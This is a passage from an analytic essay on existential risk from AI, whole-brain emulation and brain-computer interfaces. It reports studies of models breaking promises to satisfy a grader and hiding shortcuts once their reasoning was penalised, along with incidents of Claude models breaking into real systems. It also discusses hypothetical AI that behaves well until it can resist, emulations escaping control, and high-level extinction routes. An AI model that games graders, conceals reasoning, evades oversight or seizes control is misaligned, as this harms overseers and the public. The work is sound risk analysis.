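The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. Premises 3 and 5 matter most because their probabilities have the most room to rise. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 80% would raise the total from about 5% to about 10%, while lowering it to 10% would reduce the total to 1.3%.

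Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own probabilities, and the first two premises look far more likely than they did in 2021. AI now does research-level mathematics, and companies compete to sell agents that plan and act. Raising both premises to 95% and leaving the rest unchanged would bring the overall estimate to 8.9%. Carlsmith had already raised the estimate to more than 10% in a May 2022 note, which doesn't give new probabilities for the individual premises.

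These figures are less precise than they look. When Carlsmith tried low and high guesses for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. It is also hard to judge each premise as if the earlier ones were true. For premise 5, a forecaster must picture a world where AI has already done about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas, despite efforts to prevent it. Someone who pictures today's world instead will probably give too low a number.

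Splitting an argument into many steps can also make the total too low, because people are reluctant to put any step close to 100%. Carlsmith checked for this with a version that had only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. The check is weak because Carlsmith already knew the longer version's answer. The estimate also misses takeovers that could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. The other three routes are left out as well.

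Carlsmith at least defines the outcome. Many people in the industry quote a "p(doom)", but some mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization, as Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Two people who both say 10% may therefore disagree about how likely extinction is.

Premise 5 is the weakest. Researchers can test premise 3 on existing models, but nobody has seen an AI's attempt to gain power grow beyond human control. One popular objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the "checkpoints for intervention" argument, is that people would have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. People have held back other technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and scientists have refrained from cloning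 people, mainly for ethical reasons.

Correction could still fail in several ways. AI might improve so quickly that people had little time to learn from early failures. Safe systems might cost more or work less well, so that careful developers lost customers to careless ones. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after its release, until it could resist openly without risk, so a long period without trouble would be only weak evidence of safety.

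### Whether an AI could kill everyone

People could lose power permanently and still survive, as they would in the lock-in that Ord described. A 2025 study at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, looked only at extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to.

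They began with nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, and the team concluded that an AI that launched them all would probably not kill everyone. There are too many people, too spread out, for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

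The team judged engineered disease a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The forecasters defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require a disease to kill about 99.99994% of people. An AI could probably kill nearly everyone by designing several pathogens and spreading them quickly around the world, but it would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

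The last route was to overheat the planet with industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred million tonnes of the industrial gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable. The difficulty would be making that much without international monitors finding out.

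An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes, and the team concluded that it would fail without all of them:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its plan for long enough
- the ability to keep running and finish the job after society had collapsed

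The team's findings did not fully support its hypothesis. Vermeer calls extinction by AI immensely difficult but possible, and thinks someone might accidentally create a system with all four capabilities.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that killing everyone would be easy for an AI that had already taken control. It could order part of the population to kill the rest, as rulers have done in past genocides. It would also have no need to hurry, so isolation would only delay the deaths of any survivors. The reply assumes that the takeover has already happened, so it doesn't refute RAND's findings about an AI fighting a society that still governs itself. Together, the two positions suggest that the chance of a misaligned AI causing extinction depends mainly on the chance of a takeover, and then on the AI's goals afterwards.

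### Misuse by people

In the misuse route, AI does what its user asks. A person or group wants to kill vast numbers of people, and AI provides knowledge they lack for making a weapon. They make it and release it, and it spreads faster than anyone can respond.

There is good evidence that AI can provide some of the knowledge. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment by Urbina and colleagues, who used an AI system designed to find medicines to search for poisons instead. It produced thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so they could hardly cause extinction, but an AI might help design pathogens in a similar way.

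Many experts have taken comfort from the belief that turning a design into a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the laboratory bench and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this comfort is misplaced. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult laboratory work, but it doesn't show how many others would fail, and growing a pathogen takes different skills.

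Governments could misuse AI as well. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes several ways AI might start or worsen a war. Rival powers might believe that whoever led in AI would win everything, which would give those behind a reason to attack early. AI might help governments invent weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. Automated systems might also misread a situation and escalate it without anyone intending it.

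The weakest premise is that the attack would reach almost everyone. RAND found that communities that cut themselves off would be an obstacle for an AI, and they would be a bigger obstacle for a terrorist group with fewer resources. Governments have more resources than terrorists but very rarely want to kill their own populations. Defenders could also use AI to detect outbreaks and design vaccines, although a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a disease takes to spread.

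Another popular objection, which Swoboda and colleagues call the argument from human frailty, is that the danger comes from flawed people, not from the machines. That is a fair description of this route, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. If AI allowed ten times as many people to attempt a massacre, the danger would grow even though every attacker was human.

### Seizure of power by a small group

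Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all their jobs would remove that check on rulers' power.

This route requires five conditions. AI must become good enough to replace most soldiers, police and officials. A few people must control it, perhaps the leaders of a government or a company, or insiders who have secretly trained it to obey them. Their rivals and the public must fail to stop them. Their rule must become permanent, and life under it must be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

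The plan works best if the AI is perfectly obedient, so it does not depend on misalignment. Better techniques for making AI do what its operators want would reduce the chance of an AI takeover but not a takeover by people using AI, and might help the plotters. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people power, so a forecaster has to estimate that risk separately.

Measures against misuse could make a seizure of power easier. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a government that expands surveillance to catch people using dangerous AI, then gradually applies it to other purposes. Secrecy could also make a seizure easier. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, an ordinary commercial reason. But if outsiders can't tell how far ahead a company is, they may not notice when its lead becomes dangerous.

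The weakest premise is that the group's rule would be permanent. A group that took over one country would still face other countries with AI of their own, and would need a very large lead to rule the world. A steady doubling of research speed might not be enough, because rivals a few months behind could double theirs too. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, so this route depends heavily on whether Davidson's feedback loop would accelerate. The regime would then have to survive its leaders' deaths, quarrels and changes of mind.

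### Gradual loss of human influence

Humanity could also lose control without an attack or a coup. A bank might let AI approve small loans, then large ones, and eventually set the bank's strategy, because at each stage AI did the job better and more cheaply than the staff. Banks that kept people in charge would lose business. If the same thing happened in companies, armies and government departments, most of the important decisions would pass to AI even though nobody had chosen this.

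The route becomes an existential risk only if three further conditions hold. Governments that no longer depend on people's work and taxes would have to stop serving people's interests. People would have to be unable to take back control of decisions once they saw the harm, because they no longer understood the systems or could not manage without them. And the resulting world would have to be drastically worse for people.

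The weakest premise is that people who lose their work will also lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the most influential voters. Someone who fears this route could answer that pensioners have allies in workers who expect to grow old themselves. A whole population without economic value would have no such allies, and its rights would depend on institutions run largely by AI.

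The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the best argument that none of this will happen quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, which fits METR's results and Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow.

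The argument applies most directly to gradual loss of control, because slow change would give people time to pass laws and keep making important decisions themselves. The danger remains, because even slow institutions can change a great deal in fifty years, and people may be less likely to resist a change that has no obvious beginning. The argument applies less well to the other routes. A misaligned system could do harm from inside the company that built it before most organisations had adopted anything like it, and a terrorist needs only one copy of a capable model.

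### How AI models have behaved

Researchers can study the risk of extinction only indirectly, by looking for behaviour that the takeover argument predicts. One such behaviour is reward-seeking. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task well, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader will score highly. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

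In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

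The researchers then gave each copy a programming task it could not finish without a certain editing tool, made it promise a supervisor not to use the tool, and measured how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

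Whether the late version kept its word depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. The 87% was also close to its rate before it had seen any invented documents, which suggests that it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. In one transcript, the model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, then broke its promise. This is a small real example of the reply to Mitchell, since the model had the information about what its developers valued and did not act on it.

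The pattern was similar in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, and in harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents.

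There is reason for caution because the rising trend comes from one training run of one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The late version is not the product OpenAI released, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce when developers do nothing to counter it.

Developers could try to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but they might spoil this method if they penalise what models write there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%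 to 36.4%. The penalty had mainly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise models' written reasoning.

More serious behaviour has occurred outside the laboratory. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. These were incidents, not a controlled experiment, so they don't show how often such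 behaviour happens.

These findings bear mainly on Carlsmith's premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. A forecaster can estimate their effect with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose findings like these had a 90% chance of appearing if premise 3 were true and a 60% chance if it were false, because immature technology misbehaves in either case. The odds would then be multiplied by 1.5, which would raise Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 to 50% and the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. The 90% and 60% are illustrative, but they show why alarming behaviour can justify a fairly small change in the estimate.

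The findings are much weaker evidence about premise 5. None of the models tried to take lasting control of anything, and breaking a promise to finish a programming task is very far from defeating every government on Earth. People also discovered all of these failures, which is mildly encouraging evidence that such failures can be corrected. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere if the model recognised the test. Models can already recognise some tests. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues collected, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a choice between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists among the conditions for a takeover that some systems can tell whether they are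 in training or in use.

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. Swoboda and colleagues call this the distraction argument. They find no evidence that such talk caused the surge of investment in AI, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the critics are right about the distraction, a catastrophe would be no less likely. The two concerns also conflict less than they seem to over misaligned behaviour, because a model that breaks into strangers' computers or hides its shortcuts already causes problems for its users.

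## Whole-brain emulation: when it could come and how copied minds could be dangerous

An emulation could be dangerous in many of the same ways as AI, and in a few others that depend on copying people. To make one, engineers would have to record how brains behave, map a particular brain's structure, and run a model that combines the two.

### Recording, mapping and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. An emulation produces the same outputs as a brain by reproducing the brain's internal processes at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation can produce them by any method that works. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either have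 the memory or tell you that it didn't.

Researchers record brain activity while the animal is alive. Electrodes can detect single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, but only from a few thousand neurons at once. Microscopes can image up to a million neurons carrying a protein that glows when they are active, but too slowly to catch every spike. Researchers can also use light to switch on chosen neurons and see which others respond, which shows cause and effect more directly.

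Mapping happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images show which neurons connect but very little of the chemistry that determines what each connection does.

The model itself is a large set of equations. One of the simplest treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with charge:

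τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + input

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, V drops back, and the neuron sends input to those it connects to. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track the flow of ions in each. Researchers adjust the model's parameters until it matches their recordings, then test it on recordings they didn't use to adjust it. They can also connect it to a virtual body and see how it behaves.

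### Worm, fish, fly, mouse and human

The table gives the best results for five species, mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Mapped | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About half | About ten complete maps | Crawling and simple sensing |
| Zebrafish larva | – | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenes |
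| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Complete | Whole brain in simplified form, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in patients | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The cost of mapping a neuron, including checking, fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Max Schons, one of the report's authors, describes a cheaper method in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Technicians would swell the tissue to twenty times its normal size so that the connections were visible under ordinary light microscopes, label neurons with coloured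 proteins, and leave most of the checking to AI. He thinks this could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron. At that price per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion, or perhaps twice that because it has about twice as much tissue per neuron.

More money would solve many of the problems of mapping, since dead tissue stays still however long the work takes. Recording is harder. Recording a million neurons 20 times a second yields 20 million measurements a second, while recording a whole human brain 200 times a second would yield 17 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect complete recordings of mammal brains in the foreseeable future. They propose learning from worms, fish and flies how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains.

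Nobody knows whether such rules exist in a usable form. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986 but still can't emulate the worm. An experiment described in the report revealed one reason. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections.

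### How many microscopes and chips a human brain would need

A rough estimate from 2026 gives a sense of the scale. Its author had help from an AI model, which wrote most of the appendices, so the figures need checking. The scanning part works like this:

- A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Divided into cubes 10 nanometres wide, that is 5 × 10¹⁷ cubes.
- A fast electron microscope can image about 200 million cubes a second, so one machine would need about 80 years.
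- A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, and 80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years.

Ten thousand microscopes would therefore need about 19 years. The volumes are reliable. At two bytes per cube, the human scan would fill 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes), within the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues give.

The scanning speed is much less certain. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain, so the 80 years is a projection. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that a mouse brain would take 20 microscopes about five years. That is 100 microscope-years for a mouse and 240,000 for a person. The choice of resolution matters even more, because scanning in cubes 15 nanometres wide would cut the work by a factor of 3.4. For light microscopes and swollen tissue, the 2026 estimate ranges from 900,000 microscope-years with present equipment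 to 16,000 with faster optics that nobody has yet made work at the necessary resolution.

By the same estimate, one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips in the class of the H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Memory determines the number because the chips have to hold the state of every connection, which takes roughly 1 to 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The low end assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest connections without changing the person, which nobody has shown to be possible.

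In the 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or the memory of 16,000 to 32,000 chips. This agrees with the estimate but isn't an independent check, because the estimate draws on the same report.

Practical experience is less encouraging. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips. They guessed the wiring from a coarse scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Even with these simplifications, the model ran at 1/120 of real speed. Simulating a brain in detail and in real time on a similar number of chips would require much better software, as well as biological data that we don't yet have.

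### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself, and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He said it had "91% behavior accuracy" but did not explain how this was measured.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team joined a published model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 leaky neurons, to a published model of a fly's body. The combined system repeats four steps:

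1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, and activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through the brain model for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

Software separate from the brain model controls the legs. It had already been trained to imitate real flies, and Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect it. The model of the visual system, which is prominent in the video, had little influence on the fly's behaviour.

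This is why critics deny that the fly is an upload. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if three rules replaced the brain model: groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The model also lacks the roughly 15,000 neurons in the fly's nerve cord that turn commands into leg movements.

Bing Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of the nervous system of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two, and the virtual fly walked.

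Reviewers for the journal *eLife* pointed out two weaknesses in the experiment. The team didn't try random or scrambled wiring, and a worm's nervous system produces crawling rhythms that might also help with walking. Eon's method was also different, since it says it set the links between brain and body by hand. But the sphinx shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence of a lifelike brain. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and another author of the 2025 report, accepted in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is "not a full blown copy".

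A better test would replace the fly's wiring with random connections and see whether its behaviour got worse. The best evidence for Eon's approach came before the video, in 2024, when Shiu and colleagues showed that the brain model, without a body, could predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Wiring evidently carries a lot of information, at least about simple reflexes.

After the release of a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, people created more virtual flies by connecting the map to video games. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with public code did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The map is still useful because it includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked.

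### Why an emulation has to learn

The leaky-neuron equation describes how a neuron's voltage changes but keeps the strength of its connections fixed. In a real brain, some connections strengthen or weaken within seconds, longer-lasting changes take minutes to hours, and whole connections grow or disappear over days and weeks. Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories.

An emulation has to reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour, and learning is one of the main ones. A model of a human brain with fixed connections might answer a question sensibly but later have no memory of the conversation. It could not learn a job, change its mind after a long argument or get over a loss, so it would at best reproduce a few moments of the person's behaviour.

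Adding learning to an emulation is difficult because scientists would need to watch individual connections change over hours or days in a living brain, and the methods that show connections in enough detail destroy the tissue. Small errors in the learning rules could have large effects. Lack of sleep and common drugs alter people's memory and mood by changing the chemistry of learning. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start as a faithful copy and gradually become a different person.

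Headlines about the first human brain on a computer will probably appear before there is much danger, because a model that forgets everything within minutes can't carry out a plan that takes months.

Schons expects emulations of flies or fish larvae within years, and a human one "likely in the next few decades". Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That is very ambitious, because a mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly and nobody has mapped its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. A human emulation by 2076 is plausible, but one that learns and keeps the original person's character could take much longer, unless AI does most of the research.

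### Copies that sacrifice themselves for their group

An emulation that could learn could do almost any job a person can do at a computer. Its owner could copy, save, reset or delete it like any other file, and might run it faster than a human brain, though copying would probably matter more than speed. Andregg notes that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but the 2026 estimate puts the early limit for whole emulations at about five times human speed, because thousands of chips would have to exchange data at every step of the calculation.

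Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour emulations willing to die for their group. A firm could save an emulation when it is rested and fully informed, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Each copy would work at peak performance, which might multiply output several times. The firm could also try training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the rest.

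Most people would refuse to work on these terms, but the firm needs only a few who accept, because it can copy them millions of times. Some might accept because they think they would live on in a similar copy. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

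As owners made more copies, wages would fall until they just covered the cost of hardware. Emulations that insisted on staying alive would cost more per task and lose work to those that did not. Shulman expects groups of copies that sacrifice themselves for shared aims, which he calls superorganisms, to dominate any unregulated market. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them.

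Shulman then considers two powers that can each destroy the other in a surprise attack, though the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would have a strong reason not to attack, but a superorganism might tolerate the loss because it could copy the survivors as soon as it had rebuilt its computers.

The route to lock-in is more direct. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal person and regularly reset them to the same saved state, so that they never changed their minds. It might even assign a copy to watch each citizen. Such a regime would not have to fear defections, and if it ruled the world, it would be an existential catastrophe.

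The same techniques could also prevent disasters. Rival states could inspect each other's laboratories with joint teams of copies, then reset the inspectors so that they remembered no secrets. Shulman thinks such cooperation might stop a competition in which emulations edited themselves to be ever more productive until they no longer valued anything that people value now. That outcome would also be an existential catastrophe, even if the population of emulations were enormous.

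The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulations, disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that shared values are common in small groups such as teams and firms but much weaker in nations, because the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances. Copies that did different jobs would learn different things, and nobody may know how to merge that learning back into one mind. A group that kept resetting its members would lose much of this learning and innovate less.

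Hanson also thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of cooperation. Before being copied, a person could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Copies would still need to accept those terms, but would not need to be devoted to a group. Hanson concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but sees no reason to expect one that covers the whole world.

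Hanson's reply works well against the economic argument, because a firm whose workers never learn should lose to one whose workers do. It works less well against the police state, because a regime that already controlled its territory would need loyal guards more than inventive ones and could accept a poorer economy. The regime's main difficulty would be foreign rivals who kept innovating, so Shulman's tyranny would become permanent only if it first defeated or absorbed them. Neither author has data, since nobody has observed a society of copies.

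### Cheap hardware, stolen computers and open research

Whether emulations caused conflict would depend partly on how suddenly they arrived. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual.

At the 2026 price of $2 an hour per chip, an emulation that needs 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour. The world's estimated stock of AI chips at the end of 2026, about 40 million H100-equivalents, could run only 2,000 such emulations even if the chips did nothing else. Suppose instead that the first human emulation came thirty years later, and that the cost of computing had halved every three years. An emulation would then cost about $40 an hour, and the number of copies could go from one to millions almost at once. Governments would have very little time to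 write laws or reassure their rivals.

Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. More people might then have emulations at the start, which would make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

They consider computer security very important. If owners can protect their machines, anyone who wants a million copies of an emulation has to pay for the hardware, and others can see this happening. But an emulation or its backers could seize machines around the world and multiply before anyone reacted if computing power is easy to steal. States might attack first because they feared this.

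Whether research should be open also depends on whether computers can be made secure. Sharing methods would let many groups build emulations at about the same time and prevent a monopoly, but if computers are insecure, it would also help attackers. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness because they saw some reason to expect that computers could be made secure. The incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke into real systems during tests, are evidence against this, although AI may also help defenders find weaknesses first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises a different objection, that partial emulations would help people build dangerous AI.

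A war over emulation would usually be, at worst, a global catastrophe from which people could recover. Theft of computing power is a risk factor because it makes both war and takeover more likely.

### A single upload, and mass suffering

One emulated person might also try to take power alone, a scenario Bostrom called a "shriek" in 2002. The emulation would need to escape its owner's control, obtain hardware, make copies it could trust, and improve itself or its plans faster than its opponents could respond. The takeover would be an existential catastrophe if it led to permanent tyranny.

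Early emulations would be badly placed to do this. Each copy would need a large data centre, which is hard to hide and easy to switch off. Shulman expects most changes to an emulated brain to leave it impaired or mentally ill, which would make self-improvement slow. An emulation could work around this by testing changes on thousands of copies of itself and keeping the few changes that worked. A person willing to do that to their own copies would probably be less cautious or compassionate than other candidates for uploading. The risk would grow as hardware became cheaper and scientists learned which changes helped.

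*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) proposes uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, so that no single emulation could misbehave unopposed. This would help if the team members were independent and had similar computing power, but much less if one of them could secretly make more copies of itself.

Emulations could also be victims. Gizmodo's *Would It Be Evil to Build a Functional Brain* quotes the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg warning that they might "have existences not worth experiencing" or be unable to express their wishes. An owner could force a copy to work without rest, or restart it each time it refused. People who hope to preserve their own brains have a related fear, mentioned in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), that someone hostile might control the computer running their minds.

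If emulations were conscious, cheap hardware would make it possible to mistreat more minds than there have ever been people. That would be among the worst things humanity had ever done, but it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, because later generations could stop it, as earlier ones abolished legal slavery. It would become one if a permanent regime or an economic system that nobody could change kept most minds in misery. Under Bostrom's definition, emulated people would count towards the loss.

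### Whether emulations would be safer than other AI

Some people think emulations would make the future safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives two reasons: emulations should have roughly human motives and values because they derive from humans, and people should be able to predict them using the same skills they use to understand one another. Andregg likewise expects a good upload to be "aligned, with your values".

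Someone who accurately copied a kind and sensible person would not have to specify human values, which is the first difficulty in the usual argument about AI takeover. The copy would already understand that a request to cure cancer does not permit killing the patients, and it would care about them. Very few people want humanity to die out, so an emulation that seized power would probably be less likely than a misaligned AI to kill everyone.

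An emulation might still become a tyrant, as human minds sometimes do, and many dictators seemed reasonable before they gained power. An emulation might also live indefinitely, face no rivals and be surrounded by copies that agreed with it, and no psychologist has studied a person in those conditions. Copying also removes a safeguard, because some of a thousand officials running a country may refuse a monstrous order, but a thousand fresh copies of one official would probably all make the same choice.

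The argument also requires the copy to be accurate enough to keep the original's character for as long as it runs, which depends on learning rules nobody yet knows. Testers could spend a week or a month checking the copy against what the original's friends remember, but they could hardly rule out a slow change over ten years. Running the copy faster would make supervision harder, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* concedes that people may not be able to reason about minds much faster than their own.

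Employers and governments might also choose the wrong volunteers to emulate. They might pick whoever is most obedient, most productive or most willing to be deleted, rather than people who have earned others' trust. Shulman recommends selecting and testing the first emulations carefully, since later ones may all descend from them.

Even if accurate emulations were safer, they would have to arrive in time. A workshop that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites rated emulation as potentially the most useful of neuroscience's approaches to AI safety, but also the least feasible. Schons began studying emulation hoping to make AI safer, but has become less sure that it would help because AI is advancing so quickly. Emulations could take the place of more dangerous systems only if governments held back other AI for years or decades while scientists finished the work.

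## Brain-computer interfaces: mass control, sabotage and the case that the risk is small

A brain-computer interface connects a living brain to a machine, whereas an emulation would copy a mind. The main fear is that a government could use these interfaces to read or create loyalty in its citizens, and so stay in power indefinitely.

### How interfaces read and stimulate the brain

A reading interface detects the small voltages that neurons produce and passes them to a decoder, software that matches patterns of activity to words or movements. The decoder has to learn from examples. A paralysed user might try to say hundreds of sentences shown on a screen, so the software can learn which patterns go with which sounds.

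A stimulating interface sends signals into the brain. In deep brain stimulation, a pulse generator under the skin sends current along a wire to electrodes deep in the brain. The current changes how nearby neurons fire. Most of these devices stimulate continuously. Newer ones also record brain activity and adjust the current when they detect the abnormal rhythms that accompany symptoms.

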